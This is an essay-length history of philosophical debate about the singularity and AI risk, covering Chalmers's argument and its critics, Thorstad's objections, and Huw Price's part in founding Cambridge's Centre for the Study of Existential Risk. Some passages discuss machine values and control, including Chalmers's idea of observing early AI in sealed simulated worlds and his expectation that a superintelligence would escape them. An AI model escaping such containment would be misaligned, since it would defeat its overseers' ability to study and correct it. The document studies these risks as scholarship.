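**The step to AI.** Chalmers supports the first premise mainly with the emulation argument. The human brain, like every other organ, appears to be a machine, a system of parts that interact according to laws. Before long, people will be able to emulate it by simulating its inner workings closely enough to reproduce its patterns of behaviour. An emulation that behaves as a human does is AI in Chalmers's sense. So there will be AI before long, barring defeaters.

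John Searle and Ned Block had argued that a computer might imitate human behaviour perfectly and still lack understanding or consciousness. Chalmers disagreed, but his argument did not depend on settling the dispute. He measured intelligence purely by behaviour, because a machine that produced superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose had argued that the brain does things no ordinary computer program can do. Chalmers replied that both still regarded the brain as a mechanical system, so people might build an artificial system that worked in the same way.

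The remaining view is that some brain processes are not mechanical. Although Chalmers is sympathetic to dualism, the view that consciousness is something beyond the physical, he saw little evidence that consciousness affects behaviour in a way that nobody could emulate. Someone can therefore accept either his argument about machines or his philosophy of mind and reject the other.

Chalmers's second argument was based on evolution. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Carl Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that even if intelligence evolves on only one planet in a trillion, anyone who asks how hard it was to evolve will be living on such a planet. The fact that it evolved here is therefore little evidence of how hard that was. Chalmers thought that the argument survived, but in 2012 he relied on it less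 than on the emulation argument.

Chalmers based the step to AI+ on the fact that engineers can usually improve what they have made. He called a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Having babies, the standard method of producing human-level intelligence, is not extendible, because better sex does not produce more intelligent children. Machine learning probably is extendible, because people can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer.

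Brain emulation is not clearly extendible either, since improving it only produces a more accurate copy of a brain, so the first step does not lead easily to the second. Chalmers therefore needed a further claim, that emulated brains would help people find an extendible method, perhaps because the emulations would run on faster hardware or could work in large groups. The claim is reasonable, but it means that the route he argued for most carefully needs another to get beyond human level.

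The last step, to AI++, is Good's intelligence explosion. Chalmers saw that it depends on what he called the proportionality thesis, the assumption that increases in intelligence lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. For example, a machine that is 10 per cent more intelligent than its maker must be able to make a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than itself.

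If this thesis holds, gains of 10 per cent a generation are enough to reach a hundred times human intelligence, Chalmers's example of superintelligence, in 49 generations, because 1.1<sup>49</sup> is about 107. Without the thesis, progress may level off. If a gain of 10 per cent leads to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent and so on, the machines never exceed the first one's intelligence by more than about 21 per cent.

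Chalmers considered diminishing returns of this kind the most serious of the structural obstacles. He answered that small differences in ability often have large effects. As an example, he suggested that the difference between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing helped to design the computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. He also restricted the thesis, which needs to hold only for one type of machine and for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence.

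Some psychologists doubt that intelligence is a single thing, so Chalmers restated the argument in terms of two capacities. The first, G, must amplify itself, so that a system with more G can create systems with more still. The second, H, is something people care about, and it must rise when G rises far enough. G might be skill at programming, and H the ability to do science or to wage war. An explosion in G would then bring an explosion in H. This version makes it easier to see that a machine that keeps getting better at programming need not get better at everything else, which the word "intelligence" obscures. Chalmers found it more plausible that growth in G would improve scientific ability than that it would increase happiness.

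### The speed explosion

Chalmers distinguished the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", an idea he traced to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff and to Yudkowsky. Suppose that the speed of computers doubles with every two years of work by their designers, and that machines as intelligent as people take over the designing. The first doubling takes two years. The machines now think twice as fast, so they get through the next two years of work in one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months, then three months, and so on. The total time in years is

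2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4.

After four years, the machines would therefore have doubled in speed infinitely many times. If each new machine were also 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, speed and intelligence would both pass every finite limit on the same date.

Chalmers knew that this could not literally happen, because the laws of physics limit how fast anything can compute. A hundredfold gain in intelligence would take 49 generations, and would require machines more than 500 trillion times as fast as the first. But he thought human brains were probably nowhere near the physical limits, so there could be much room for improvement before the doubling stopped.

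His time spans also depend on speed. At two years each, 49 generations take 98 years, which is too long to count as "soon after". Machines that worked ten times as fast as people would need about ten years, even if they never got any faster, so his argument does not depend on a speed explosion. It does assume that designing better machines consists mostly of thinking, which a faster computer can speed up, rather than building factories and waiting for experiments.

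### What the machines would value

This argument does not settle whether superintelligence would be good or bad. Chalmers thought the outcome depended largely on the machines' values, and that a powerful AI+ with the wrong values would lead to disaster by human standards. His example, a machine that values scientific progress and is neutral about human existence, poses the same danger as Bostrom's paperclip maker.

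Chalmers considered how people might give machines better values. Programmers who write an AI directly can try to write its goals as well, but if they train it or let it evolve, they have less control and can only reward the behaviour they want. He found evolution particularly worrying, because creatures selected for their success at reproducing are unlikely to defer to another species. Choosing the goal is also difficult, because a machine whose goal is to satisfy human desires might achieve it most easily by changing those desires.

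Even good values might not last, because each generation of machines would have to pass them on to the next. Chalmers imagined a crisis in which a machine has to create a powerful successor at once to save the world, with no time to get the successor's values right. Yudkowsky hoped for AI whose makers could prove that it and all its descendants would stay friendly. Chalmers considered this an ideal, but thought it optimistic to expect it of the first AI. He more modestly suggested trying to reach AI+ by emulating or enhancing human brains, which would start with human values, including their faults. Another option was to make the first machines strongly averse to creating successors, and to study each generation before allowing the next. He also proposed external restraints, chiefly building and observing early AI in simulated worlds with as little communication as possible, though he expected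 that a superintelligence that tried to get out would succeed. He acknowledged that commercial or military competition might lead people to ignore all these precautions.

An eighteenth-century dispute between David Hume and Immanuel Kant has practical consequences for AI. Hume held that reason does not determine what anybody should want, so a perfectly rational being could have any values. Kant held that some values are more rational than others, and that a fully rational being would also be fully moral. If Hume is right, a machine will have good values only if somebody puts them there. Most writers on AI risk side with Hume, and the orthogonality thesis that Bostrom later defended in *Superintelligence* is a Humean view.

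If Kant is right, an intelligence explosion might bring a "morality explosion" with it, and superintelligent machines would presumably be benign. They would also be harder to control, because they might reject their makers' values as irrational. Chalmers noted that Kant's view alone is not enough to make the machines benign. Their intelligence would also have to come with rationality in Kant's sense, which may have morality built into it, and a machine could be superb at science and strategy without it. Chalmers leaned towards Hume but was not certain. That is a sensible position for someone worried about AI risk, because wrongly trusting Kant could be fatal, and preparing for Hume to be right would do comparatively little harm even if Kant turned out to be correct.

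### The forecasts

The argument allowed centuries for human-level AI, but in 2010 Chalmers himself put the probability of it before 2100 at "somewhere over one-half" and wrote that he would be surprised to see it within three decades. He thought forecasts based on computer hardware were a poor guide, because the bottleneck was software and nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

As of 2026, with fourteen years of the three decades left, this forecast looks too cautious. AI systems have solved famous open problems in mathematics, and they often finish programming work that would take a skilled person a day or more. Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour and sets the bar for AI at an average human, so these achievements count heavily toward meeting it. They may not be enough, because the same systems are weaker at open-ended research and physical tasks, and a person of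 average intelligence is competent at a very wide range of tasks. Still, few people who follow the field would now be surprised by human-level AI before 2040. His forecast for 2100 has held up better, at least partly because it committed him to very little.

He did better on methods. He doubted that anyone would reach AI by writing a program directly, and he listed machine learning, which produced today's systems, as a possible route. But brain emulation, his main reason for believing the first premise, has contributed almost nothing.

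### The symposium

At a party closing the 2010 consciousness conference in Tucson, Arizona, Chalmers and Uziel Awret discussed the lecture Chalmers had given there. Awret offered to build a special issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* around it. Awret (2012) writes in *Introduction* that so many commentaries arrived, some invited and others submitted, that they filled two issues. He thought Chalmers was the first to give the singularity a detailed and comprehensive philosophical analysis. Awret later edited a book, *The Singularity* (2016), which has an entry in Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2017).

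There were 26 contributions. Nine of the contributors were academic philosophers and eight were AI researchers, and the rest included a physicist, a neuroscientist, a psychiatrist and an economist. Chalmers sorted the articles by attitude:

| Attitude to a singularity | Articles |
|---|---|
| Thinks it likely | 4 |
| Leans that way or discusses it sympathetically | about 11 |
| Mildly sceptical | 3 |
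| Wholly sceptical | about 7 |

The article missing from the table is presumably Richard Brown's, which is about consciousness. Six of the eight AI researchers were in the two favourable groups, whereas the Asilomar panel had expressed "overall skepticism". But people who agree to write about the singularity are not typical of their profession, and several of the six, such as Ray Kurzweil and Jürgen Schmidhuber, had promoted such ideas for years.

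Chalmers had hoped that a formal argument would force critics to say where they disagreed. In his 2012 reply he called this a partial success, since only three of the seven outright sceptics dealt with the argument in detail.

Daniel Dennett, the best-known philosopher among the commentators and an old opponent of Chalmers on consciousness, spent most of his article on that disagreement. His one concrete objection about the singularity was that any measure of intelligence people devise will be too centred on humans to be much use for machines. Chalmers answered that a human-centred measure at least captures something humans care about, so an intelligence explosion by that measure would still matter enormously.

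Dennett also thought that people should worry about their dependence on the internet instead, and the AI researcher Drew McDermott thought they should worry about environmental catastrophe and nuclear war. Chalmers replied that the importance of one topic does not make another unimportant. If there is even a 1 per cent chance of a singularity in the next century, he wrote, it is a good idea for at least a hundred people to think hard about it now, which leaves thousands to think about the internet and millions to think about the environment. Thinking about a singularity might do no good, but nobody could tell without trying. This is one of the most persuasive things he wrote on the subject, because a reader can doubt almost every step of the argument for AI++ and still agree with it.

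Jesse Prinz, another philosopher, argued that if a singularity is likely, then superintelligent beings have probably already run great numbers of simulated worlds, and most people who think they live in the original world are simulated. Prinz added that the simulators would probably destroy us before we became clever enough to threaten them, so a singularity would be unlikely after all. Chalmers had some sympathy with the premise about simulations. But he thought that superintelligent scientists would run them by the million and leave most of them unwatched, as people today leave a computer running overnight, and an unwatched simulation is little threat to anybody. Prinz also suggested that people might wipe themselves out by ordinary means, such as disease or weapons. Chalmers could concede this because his conclusion only applies if there are no defeaters, but the likelier the defeaters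 are, the less useful his conclusion is for predicting what will happen.

Robin Hanson complained that the conclusion was too weak to be interesting. He argued that human intelligence is already growing through cultural development and the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores by about three points a decade. Given time, he said, this growth will reach AI++ whether or not Good's argument holds. Chalmers replied that three points a decade comes to 90 points in 300 years, which might take people to the level of AI+ but is far smaller than the gap in intelligence between a mouse and a human.

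Hanson's other disagreement with Chalmers matters more for AI risk. Hanson compared the conflict between people and machines to conflicts between generations, and proposed managing it the same way, through law and contracts. The old pay the young to keep certain loyalties, and Hanson suggested people could do the same with machines. Chalmers doubted that people would have much to offer beings so much more powerful, or that such beings would have a reason to respect human law. He pointed to what has tended to happen when invaders met indigenous societies. Contracts might work with machines whose values were close enough to ours, but people would first have to get those values right, which was the problem Hanson had hoped to avoid.

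McDermott came closest to the weak point when he objected that a series of ever smaller improvements approaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his argument ruled this out by definition, because each machine must improve on the last by at least a fixed amount. That is a fair reply to McDermott's wording, but it only shifts the doubt to the claim that there will always be such a next machine. Chalmers agreed that everything might depend on that claim, the proportionality thesis, and said he was mildly disappointed that no commentator had concentrated on it. Judging by Awret's summary, one of them, the AI researcher Igor Aleksander, at least touched on it by arguing that gains in intelligence may bring diminishing returns in design ability.

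A teacher in an audience at Berkeley had given Chalmers a good way to test the thesis. A "superteacher" would be better than every existing teacher at all kinds of teaching, including training teachers, so it could train even better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion". Hardly anyone believes this. Chalmers thought the likely flaw was that a teacher who is 10 per cent better does not produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better, partly because pupils' brains have limited capacity. A defender of Good has to explain why designing AI is different.

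### Thorstad's critique

Twelve years later a philosopher did concentrate on the proportionality thesis. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, accepted for the sake of argument that machines might reach something like human intelligence. What he doubted was that they would then improve so fast for so long. David Thorstad, who teaches at Vanderbilt University, gave five reasons:

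- A claim that machines will come to exceed people as people exceed mice is extraordinary, and needs extraordinary evidence.
- Good ideas become harder to find, as fish do in a pond where people have already caught the easy ones. In the 1950s a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it led to less than one.
- A single bottleneck can hold up the whole process. If engineers speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm without limit but can do nothing about the remaining tenth, the whole runs at most ten times faster.
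- Growth runs into physical limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom.
- Exponential growth in computing power has tended to produce only linear gains in performance, for example at chess and in weather forecasting.

Thorstad next examined Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis, which he found amounted to the comparison between Turing and an average person. He objected that the example comes from the beginning of computing, when many easy discoveries remained, so it doesn't show whether large returns will continue through dozens of generations. He also objected that it conflates intelligence with the ability to design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing and still unable to design a computer.

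Both objections are correct, and they leave the proportionality thesis with very little direct support. Chalmers had said it had "some plausibility", which was about right. But Thorstad's general case is more damaging to Bostrom than to Chalmers, because it is aimed mostly at a very fast explosion, such as a model of Bostrom's in which intelligence grows a thousandfold in about 18 months. Thorstad remarks that if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years, which he considers too slow for an explosion. Twenty years is well within the "decades" that Chalmers allowed. At 2 per cent growth a year, the same increase would take almost 350 years, which would be too slow for Chalmers's argument as well. So a critic of Chalmers has to show that progress will be slow over decades, which is harder than showing that it will not be explosive over months.

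Thorstad's point about research shows why that is hard. Between 1971 and 2014, he reports, the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of eighteen. The number of transistors on a chip still kept doubling about every two years, because companies put vastly more people and money into the work. Human researchers are slow to train and limited in number, so this could not continue indefinitely. Copies of a machine that does research would be much quicker to produce. Whether they would multiply fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of the problems is an empirical question that neither Thorstad's examples nor Chalmers's thesis settles.

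Others have answered the recent sceptics along these lines. In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Tom Davidson of Forethought Research and the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one. They argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety, and they add evidence from machine learning that strong growth is plausible too. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that machines that improve themselves could still quickly become dangerously more capable. This position gives up much of what made the singularity exciting in 2010, including the prospect of reaching infinity within four years, but keeps most of the reason for concern.

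Thorstad has not changed his mind, and he discussed his criticisms again in October 2025 on Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*. He also makes a practical complaint, that belief in the singularity helped to move charitable money away from global health and towards preventing catastrophes from AI. Chalmers's argument from a 1 per cent chance does not rebut this complaint, because it justifies having a hundred people think about the problem but doesn't by itself establish how much money should be spent on it.

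### Chalmers on AI risk since 2023

Chalmers is now a professor at New York University. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like reducing the risks of pandemics and nuclear war (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). The center lists both Chalmers and Dennett as signatories. Eleven years earlier, Dennett had thought the internet a more pressing subject.

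In the 2010 paper, Chalmers asked people to think about a possible singularity but declined to decide whether it would be good or bad. By signing the statement, he went further and asked governments and everyone else to treat extinction as an urgent danger, though the statement gives no probability and proposes no policy. One reader of *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs top academics*, an internet forum discussion, was heartened to see his name among the signatories because he had not been "super vocal" about the issue. In recent years he has also returned in public to consciousness, the subject that made his name. The American journalist Chris Hayes interviewed him about whether AI systems have an inner life for Why Is This Happening?'s *Are you a ‘PHILOSOPHICAL ZOMBIE’?* (2026).

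## Huw Price at Cambridge: from the philosophy of time to a research centre

Huw Price worked on the philosophy of time, and took up AI risk after a conversation in a taxi. Chalmers and Bostrom had been thinking about superintelligent machines since they were students, but Price had taken the subject seriously for only about a year when he co-wrote a short essay on AI for the general public in August 2012. In it, he recommended Chalmers's paper on the singularity to anyone who wanted a thorough analysis.

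Price directed the Centre for Time at the University of Sydney from 2002 to 2012, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which he later co-founded at Cambridge. His book *Time's Arrow and Archimedes' Point* (1996) is about why the past seems so different from the future when nearly all the laws of physics work equally well in both directions. Price argued that many explanations assume the difference they are supposed to explain. For example, physicists readily assume that two particles are uncorrelated before they collide, but would never assume this about them afterwards. He wanted people to examine such habits from an imagined standpoint outside time. He also thought that some puzzles of quantum mechanics might become easier if a later measurement could affect an earlier state.

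Price is also a pragmatist about language. He asks what people do with a word such as "truth" or "cause", whereas many philosophers ask what it stands for. He thinks the idea of truth gives people who disagree a reason to keep arguing until one of them gives way, and that explaining this may leave little to say about what truth is. Plenty of philosophers take this approach to morality, and Price extends it to everything, including science, in *Naturalism Without Mirrors* (2011).

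Both interests appear in his later writing about AI. He treated human intelligence as a local accident that people mistake for a fixed feature of the world, and he told readers to ask what intelligence does.

### A taxi in Copenhagen

Price met Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped create Skype, at a conference on the nature of time in August 2011. FQXi, which funds research on the foundations of physics, held the first part of the conference on a ship that sailed from Bergen and the rest in Copenhagen. The schedule lists Price on a panel about the universe in Copenhagen on 29 August.

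In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, a New York Times essay, Price (2013) recalled sharing a taxi with Tallinn and asking what he was working on. In Price's account, Tallinn spent much of his time trying to reduce the danger from AI, and thought he was as likely to die in an AI-related accident as from heart disease or cancer. In the version Price gave for a University of Cambridge announcement in 2012, Tallinn thought an AI accident more likely than either disease, but only in his pessimistic moments. Both estimates are startling, since heart disease and cancer each cause about a quarter of deaths in rich countries.

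Price already knew of Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, but he had never met anybody who found it as worrying as Tallinn did. He was impressed that Tallinn had spent his career with computers and was trying to do something about the problem.

Tallinn gave a talk at the conference on 30 August, and the next day one listener disagreed with him in *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011), a post on the physics blog Backreaction. The blogger thought AI would take much longer to arrive than Tallinn expected, because the hard part would be building something that ran as reliably as a human body for long enough to learn how the world works. The blogger also thought a really intelligent species would know better than to destroy life, and saw no reason to be bothered if such a species took over, as long as nobody suffered in the transition.

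When he met Tallinn, Price was about to move to Cambridge as Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy. He noted that Russell had spent his last years trying to protect humanity from nuclear war. At Cambridge, he already knew the cosmologist Martin Rees, Master of Trinity College and a former president of the Royal Society, whose 2003 book *Our Final Century* was about threats to human survival. Rees worried most about biotechnology. Price thought he could be a useful "catalyst" between Rees and Tallinn and the people around each of them.

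According to Hebden's *Playing with Technological Dominoes* (2015), Price and Rees arranged for Tallinn to give a public lecture at Cambridge, where the three met and agreed to establish CSER. Price took Tallinn to dinner at Trinity, where colleagues queued to shake Tallinn's hand and thank him for keeping them in touch with distant grandchildren. Price dates the centre's beginning to the launch of its website in June 2012. Under Rees's influence, the centre soon covered synthetic biology, runaway climate change and geoengineering as well as AI.

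### The suspicious package

Price and Tallinn first made their case to the public in August 2012 in *Artificial intelligence*, an essay for The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers. They compared AI to a suspicious package. Police send an expensive robot to examine such packages even though they know that very few turn out to be bombs. If AI could be "the last bomb the human species ever encounters", they argued, similar caution would make sense even for a small risk. They added that nobody knew enough to say that the risk was small.

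They then explained why human-level AI might be possible. Sceptics pointed to the field's record of hype and disappointment, but people had once said similar things about heavier-than-air flight. Nature had already produced both intelligence and flight, in brains and birds. They argued that human intelligence was fixed, while computing power was doubling every two years and software was taking over one task after another, such as chess and handwriting recognition. They wrote that a rising curve and a horizontal line "seem destined to intersect".

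This is the weakest step in the essay. A curve can rise steeply and still level off below the line, as critics had pointed out about Good's intelligence explosion. The curve also measures computing power, while the line represents a level of intelligence. Price and Tallinn partly admitted this later in the essay, when they wrote that nobody knew how big the gap was because nobody knew exactly what made human thought different from the learning algorithms of the day.

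They were more careful about which tasks matter. Losing to a computer at chess hurts only a grandmaster's pride, but computers that write programs better than people do would control the speed of technological progress. Those computers would probably not be hostile, since hostility is an animal emotion, but they might be indifferent to people. Their example was gorillas, which are dying out mostly because people control the environment in ways that happen to harm gorillas, and rarely because anyone hates them.

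Price and Tallinn attributed most of these claims to "the pessimists", although one of the two men was a pessimist himself. Speaking for themselves, they recommended only that people stop treating intelligent machines as science fiction and begin serious research on making them safe.

### The announcement of November 2012

In November 2012 the University of Cambridge announced that a philosopher, a scientist and a software engineer were proposing a new centre. Price, the philosopher, thought that intelligence might escape "the constraints of biology" "this century or next", a range nearly as wide as the few centuries that Chalmers had allowed. He stressed that nobody could predict this with certainty, and considered that a reason for more research.

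The university's article opened with Good's 1965 paper but gave the wrong place of publication. Good had thought that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine, whereas the new centre's founders were asking whether such a machine might cause human extinction.

Cambridge had recently celebrated its 800th anniversary, and Price joked that the centre aimed to reduce the risk that nobody would be around for the 1,000th. He conceded that some of the ideas sounded like science fiction, and argued that this was part of the problem. If the risks were real, it was "an additional danger" that scholars might avoid studying them for what he called sociological reasons. He hoped that Cambridge could make the subject academically respectable, and this ambition became central to his thinking about how the centre should work. Newspapers responded with headlines about the "Terminator"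 films.

### The volcano

Price gave his fullest argument in The New York Times on 27 January 2013. He compared human intelligence to a mountain, and chose Mount Fuji, a volcano. People have lived on its peak for hundreds of generations, and its height lets them dominate everything around it. His argument has three steps:

1. The level and general shape of human intelligence are highly contingent. Evolution produced the brain under tight limits of time, energy and raw materials. It had to start from whatever animals existed, and the result had to fit through a mammal's birth canal.
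2. This accidental endowment is nevertheless essential to people. It accounts for their success as a species and has a lot to do with what they take themselves to be.
3. Technology is likely to give people a way round the biological limits, either by altering human minds or by building machines that do what brains do, only much faster and better.

If all three are true, the one constant in human history is about to change. Price thought people were badly equipped to understand such a change, let alone predict it. He wasn't sure who "we" would be afterwards. Humans might survive alongside superior machines, extend their minds with technology, or turn into something that only thought of itself as descended from humans.

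Price's argument doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. It would still hold if machines overtook people gradually over a hundred years. This makes his case easier to accept than Bostrom's or Chalmers's, which both have to explain why superintelligence would follow soon after human-level AI. It is also less alarming, because a gradual change would give people time to adjust.

The second step is open to an objection. Price wrote that the human brain has been essentially constant for many thousands of years, yet people have become far better at controlling their surroundings only recently. An unchanging brain cannot by itself explain that improvement, so much of it must have come from the knowledge that people accumulate and pass on, which Price mentioned in a parenthesis as "cultural inheritance". A machine that outdid every individual person might therefore still be less capable than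 a civilisation. But it could read what the civilisation had written down, so the objection probably bears more on how soon Price should have expected trouble than on whether he should have expected it at all.

The three steps also don't imply that the outcome will be bad. Price saw "no compelling grounds for confidence" that people would come through the transition in reasonable shape, and he thought this lack of grounds was itself a cause for concern. He put the burden of proof on the optimists. He defended that position at length ten years later in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023), where he criticised the journal *Nature* for dismissing the risk.

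### What intelligence does

Price expected most resistance to the third step, and he answered three kinds of critic.

Some critics complained that nobody knows what intelligence is, so the claim that machines will have more of it is unclear. Price gave them "a pragmatist's answer", which was to think about what intelligence does. Roughly speaking, people are distinctive because they control their environment much better than any other species. One can then ask, without using the word "intelligence", whether machines might some day do this even better. A critic might object that "control" is unclear too, but Price thought this would be hard to maintain when machines already drove cars.

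Chalmers had similarly restated his argument in terms of one capacity that amplifies itself and another that people care about. Price's version is less precise, and even a thermostat controls its environment in a small way. But he only needed a rough scale, and the comparison between people and other animals provides one. Several years later, critics asked how Cambridge could set up a centre to study the future of intelligence without knowing what intelligence was. According to an interview for the Templeton World Charity Foundation, Price gave the same reply and told them to look at the things people can do that even gorillas and chimpanzees cannot. On this view, the word "intelligence" refers to whatever explains that difference.

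Other critics thought that human minds differ fundamentally from computers. Price was willing to suppose that they do, and that no computer will ever write philosophy or appreciate the sublime. He asked why a machine would need those abilities to control the planet. People who worry about AI often fear accidents with "dumb optimizers", machines with simple goals, such as Bostrom's paperclip maker. Price's example was an automated factory that makes IKEA furniture. The factory's inability to do philosophy wouldn't make it any safer.

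In the best passage of the essay, Price showed that someone can share the doubts that Searle, Dreyfus and others had argued over for decades, about whether machines could really understand anything, and still have reason to worry. He did not show that a machine could be clever enough to seize the world's resources while lacking everything these critics consider special about human thought. Dreyfus believed that computers lacked the practical skill people use to cope with ordinary situations, and a machine would need a good deal of that skill to take over the world.

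### The two blows

Price's more direct answer, which was also meant for critics who pointed to AI's poor record, had two parts. He called the first "the blow to the head". He argued that "the glop inside our skulls" does most of what put people on their peak, and that anyone who understands how the brain does it understands, at least in principle, how to do it artificially. He thought this might fail in two ways. Biology might have reached some fundamental maximum that nobody could improve on, or working out how the brain operates might be beyond human ability for the foreseeable future. He asked his readers whether they would bet their grandchildren on either.

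"The blow from below" challenges anyone who thinks that AI will stop short of the human level. Price asked such critics how far AI could get, for example to the level of our fish ancestors or the early mammals. Wherever they drew the line, he wanted to know what biology did next that no machine could do. He had no idea what the answer could be.

The blow to the head is a short version of Chalmers's emulation argument and is equally strong, because it is hard to deny that a brain is a physical thing that people can study. The blow from below is newer. It works well against a critic who believes in an absolute barrier, since evolution moved from fish to people by small changes, none of which looks like magic. It is less effective against someone who thinks that each step is possible but harder than the one before. That critic can accept that there is no barrier and still expect the process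 to take a thousand years.

Taking this into account, Price saw no good reason to believe that intelligence would never escape from the head, or that it would fail to do so "in time scales we could reasonably care about". This is a much weaker claim than a forecast, because he gave no date or probability.

### How worried was Price?

Price claimed no great expertise on AI. He wrote that he had not yet seen a strong case for being as pessimistic as Tallinn had been in the taxi, and noted that Tallinn was not always so gloomy. The scholars he had met agreed that technological risks were important and neglected but disagreed about which was worst. A Cambridge zoologist, for example, feared designer bacteria and found AI risk comparatively far-fetched. The zoologist admitted to being no expert, and added that even experts do little better than chance in many areas. Price cited the evidence about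 experts as a good reason for his own modesty.

Price gave a number only later, in the interview for the Templeton foundation. He guessed that AI and synthetic biology each had a chance of between "naught" and 10 per cent of causing an existential catastrophe this century. He again pointed out that he was a philosopher and had based his estimate mostly on talking to people who knew more. Even the top of that range is well below the risk Tallinn had described to him in the taxi.

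Price nevertheless worried more about AI than about the centre's other subjects, because he thought its possible outcomes were extreme. Synthetic biology has many ordinary potential benefits and a small chance of disaster, but he pictured the likelihood of AI's outcomes as a U-shaped curve, with utopia at one end, dystopia at the other and not much in between. He credited this idea to Good, whose megakeynes might turn out to be positive or negative.

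Price also partly answered people like the Backreaction blogger, who would not mind if a better species replaced ours. He distinguished several ways humanity might end. In the bleakest, people die out and leave no successor. In others, everyone gradually merges with technology, or machines that have the qualities people value in one another take over, and people might think of them as their children. A person could reasonably dread all of these or only the first, but nobody has a reason to welcome the first, which is what would follow if the furniture factory took over and later ran down.

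The newspaper essay ends with a comparison to seat belts that came from Tallinn. Most people agree that wearing one makes sense, although an accident is unlikely and a belt occasionally makes things worse. Yet many people don't bother in taxis, perhaps because caution isn't cool or, especially if they are English, because they might hurt the driver's feelings. Price thought that worrying about catastrophe had the same image problem, and he extended the comparison by reminding readers that all the children were in the back.

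### How readers answered

Three days later, Eyal Dechter replied in *Is AI scary?*, a post on a machine-learning blog that Princeton University now hosts (Dechter, 2013). Dechter, who was working on an AI algorithm with "something evolutionary about it", was responding to the passage about the blow to the head. He wrote that he was "not remotely worried" and that many months of toil had informed his pessimism about the technology.

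The essay partly answers this objection. Price had acknowledged in that passage that the task might be beyond people for the foreseeable future, so a researcher's report that AI is hard does not contradict him. Months of work on one algorithm are also better evidence about the next few years than about the next fifty. Bart Selman later recalled that many AI researchers became more concerned once machine perception began to work, which suggests that their earlier confidence depended heavily on the state of the technology at the time.

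But the passage was open to criticism. The question about betting one's grandchildren does not show that the danger is likely enough to deserve attention, because one could ask it about almost any catastrophe that nobody can rule out. Dechter took Price to mean that the possible danger makes the subject important whether or not a singularity is likely. A reader who thinks the probability is near zero needs a reason to raise it, and "I have no idea what it could be" is a weak reason from someone who disclaims expertise. The seat belt comparison is a better reply, because wearing one takes almost no effort, and in 2013 a few researchers in Cambridge would have cost very little compared with what governments and companies spent on technology.

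Readers already concerned about AI risk were more welcoming. In *[LINK] NYT Article about Existential Risk from AI* (2013), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the first poster found nothing new in the essay but was pleased to see the subject get mainstream attention. Another reader called it one of the only mainstream articles that understood how an AI could be dangerous without being malicious, and praised Price for not bringing up killer robots from films. Readers there were much less pleased with the comments on the newspaper's website, which they thought missed the point, and one urged the others to post better ones.

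Some LessWrong users already admired Price's philosophy. One recommended his papers on naturalism and truth as a corrective to what most people on the forum believed. Another had enjoyed those papers but couldn't see how his kind of pragmatism could apply to science as well as morals.

Price had written in his essay that intelligence would escape the constraints of biology. In the forum's one real objection, a reader replied that advanced machines would also be biological, because they too would be products of cumulative evolution. Another reader answered that people don't normally use "biological" that way, and that Price hadn't either. Price meant constraints such as the width of the birth canal, which don't apply to a computer whether or not one calls it alive.

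Another reader wrote that the argument needs no definition of intelligence, since Chalmers had already stated its key premises without using the concept. This supports Price's decision to leave the definition out. His version was also simpler than Chalmers's, and someone else in the discussion noted that Price was writing for people at breakfast.

### Money and staff

In early 2013 CSER consisted of three founders, a website and a growing list of advisers, among them Stephen Hawking and David Chalmers. It had no research staff or long-term funding. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, had begun helping to build it up in November 2012. He told Hebden that people wrongly imagine a university gives money to anyone who sets up a centre with famous people.

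Price, Rees, Bostrom and the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta applied to the European Research Council for a five-year programme called "A New Science of Existential Risk". Their proposal reached the final round but was rejected, CSER reported when it announced two new private donors. One of them, Matt Wage, worked in finance and belonged to 80,000 Hours, an organisation in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find and fund what does the most good. The other, Victoria Elenowitz, managed a fund for start-up companies in New York. Tallinn had provided the first money. For its first few years, CSER depended on a few rich people who already cared about the subject, much as Bostrom's institute had depended on James Martin.

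The centre still had no premises in April 2015, when Hebden described it as a network of people. It had just begun a monthly seminar with a debate on experiments that make bird flu spread between mammals. The Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch calculated that a year of such work in one laboratory carries a toll of at least 2,000 expected deaths, because an accidental release is unlikely but could kill more than a billion people. He thought the work would be too dangerous even if his figure were a thousand times too high. Derek Smith of Cambridge, who had helped to write up one of the experiments, replied that without such research nobody could tell whether to spend millions preparing for a natural pandemic. The debate was not about AI, but Lipsitch's argument has the same form as the suspicious package example, except that he could estimate the risk numerically.

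The centre received grants in 2015, including one from the Templeton World Charity Foundation for a three-year project on extreme technological risk. Ó hÉigeartaigh told the foundation's interviewer that its money had paid for five postdoctoral researchers, and that traditional funders found it hard to support work across so many disciplines. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2016) reports in *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Update* that the centre grew from one researcher to eight in the year to August 2016. Yang Liu worked with Price on decision theory for advanced AI, Simon Beard studied the ethics of future generations, and others worked on biotechnology, disaster law and forecasting methods.

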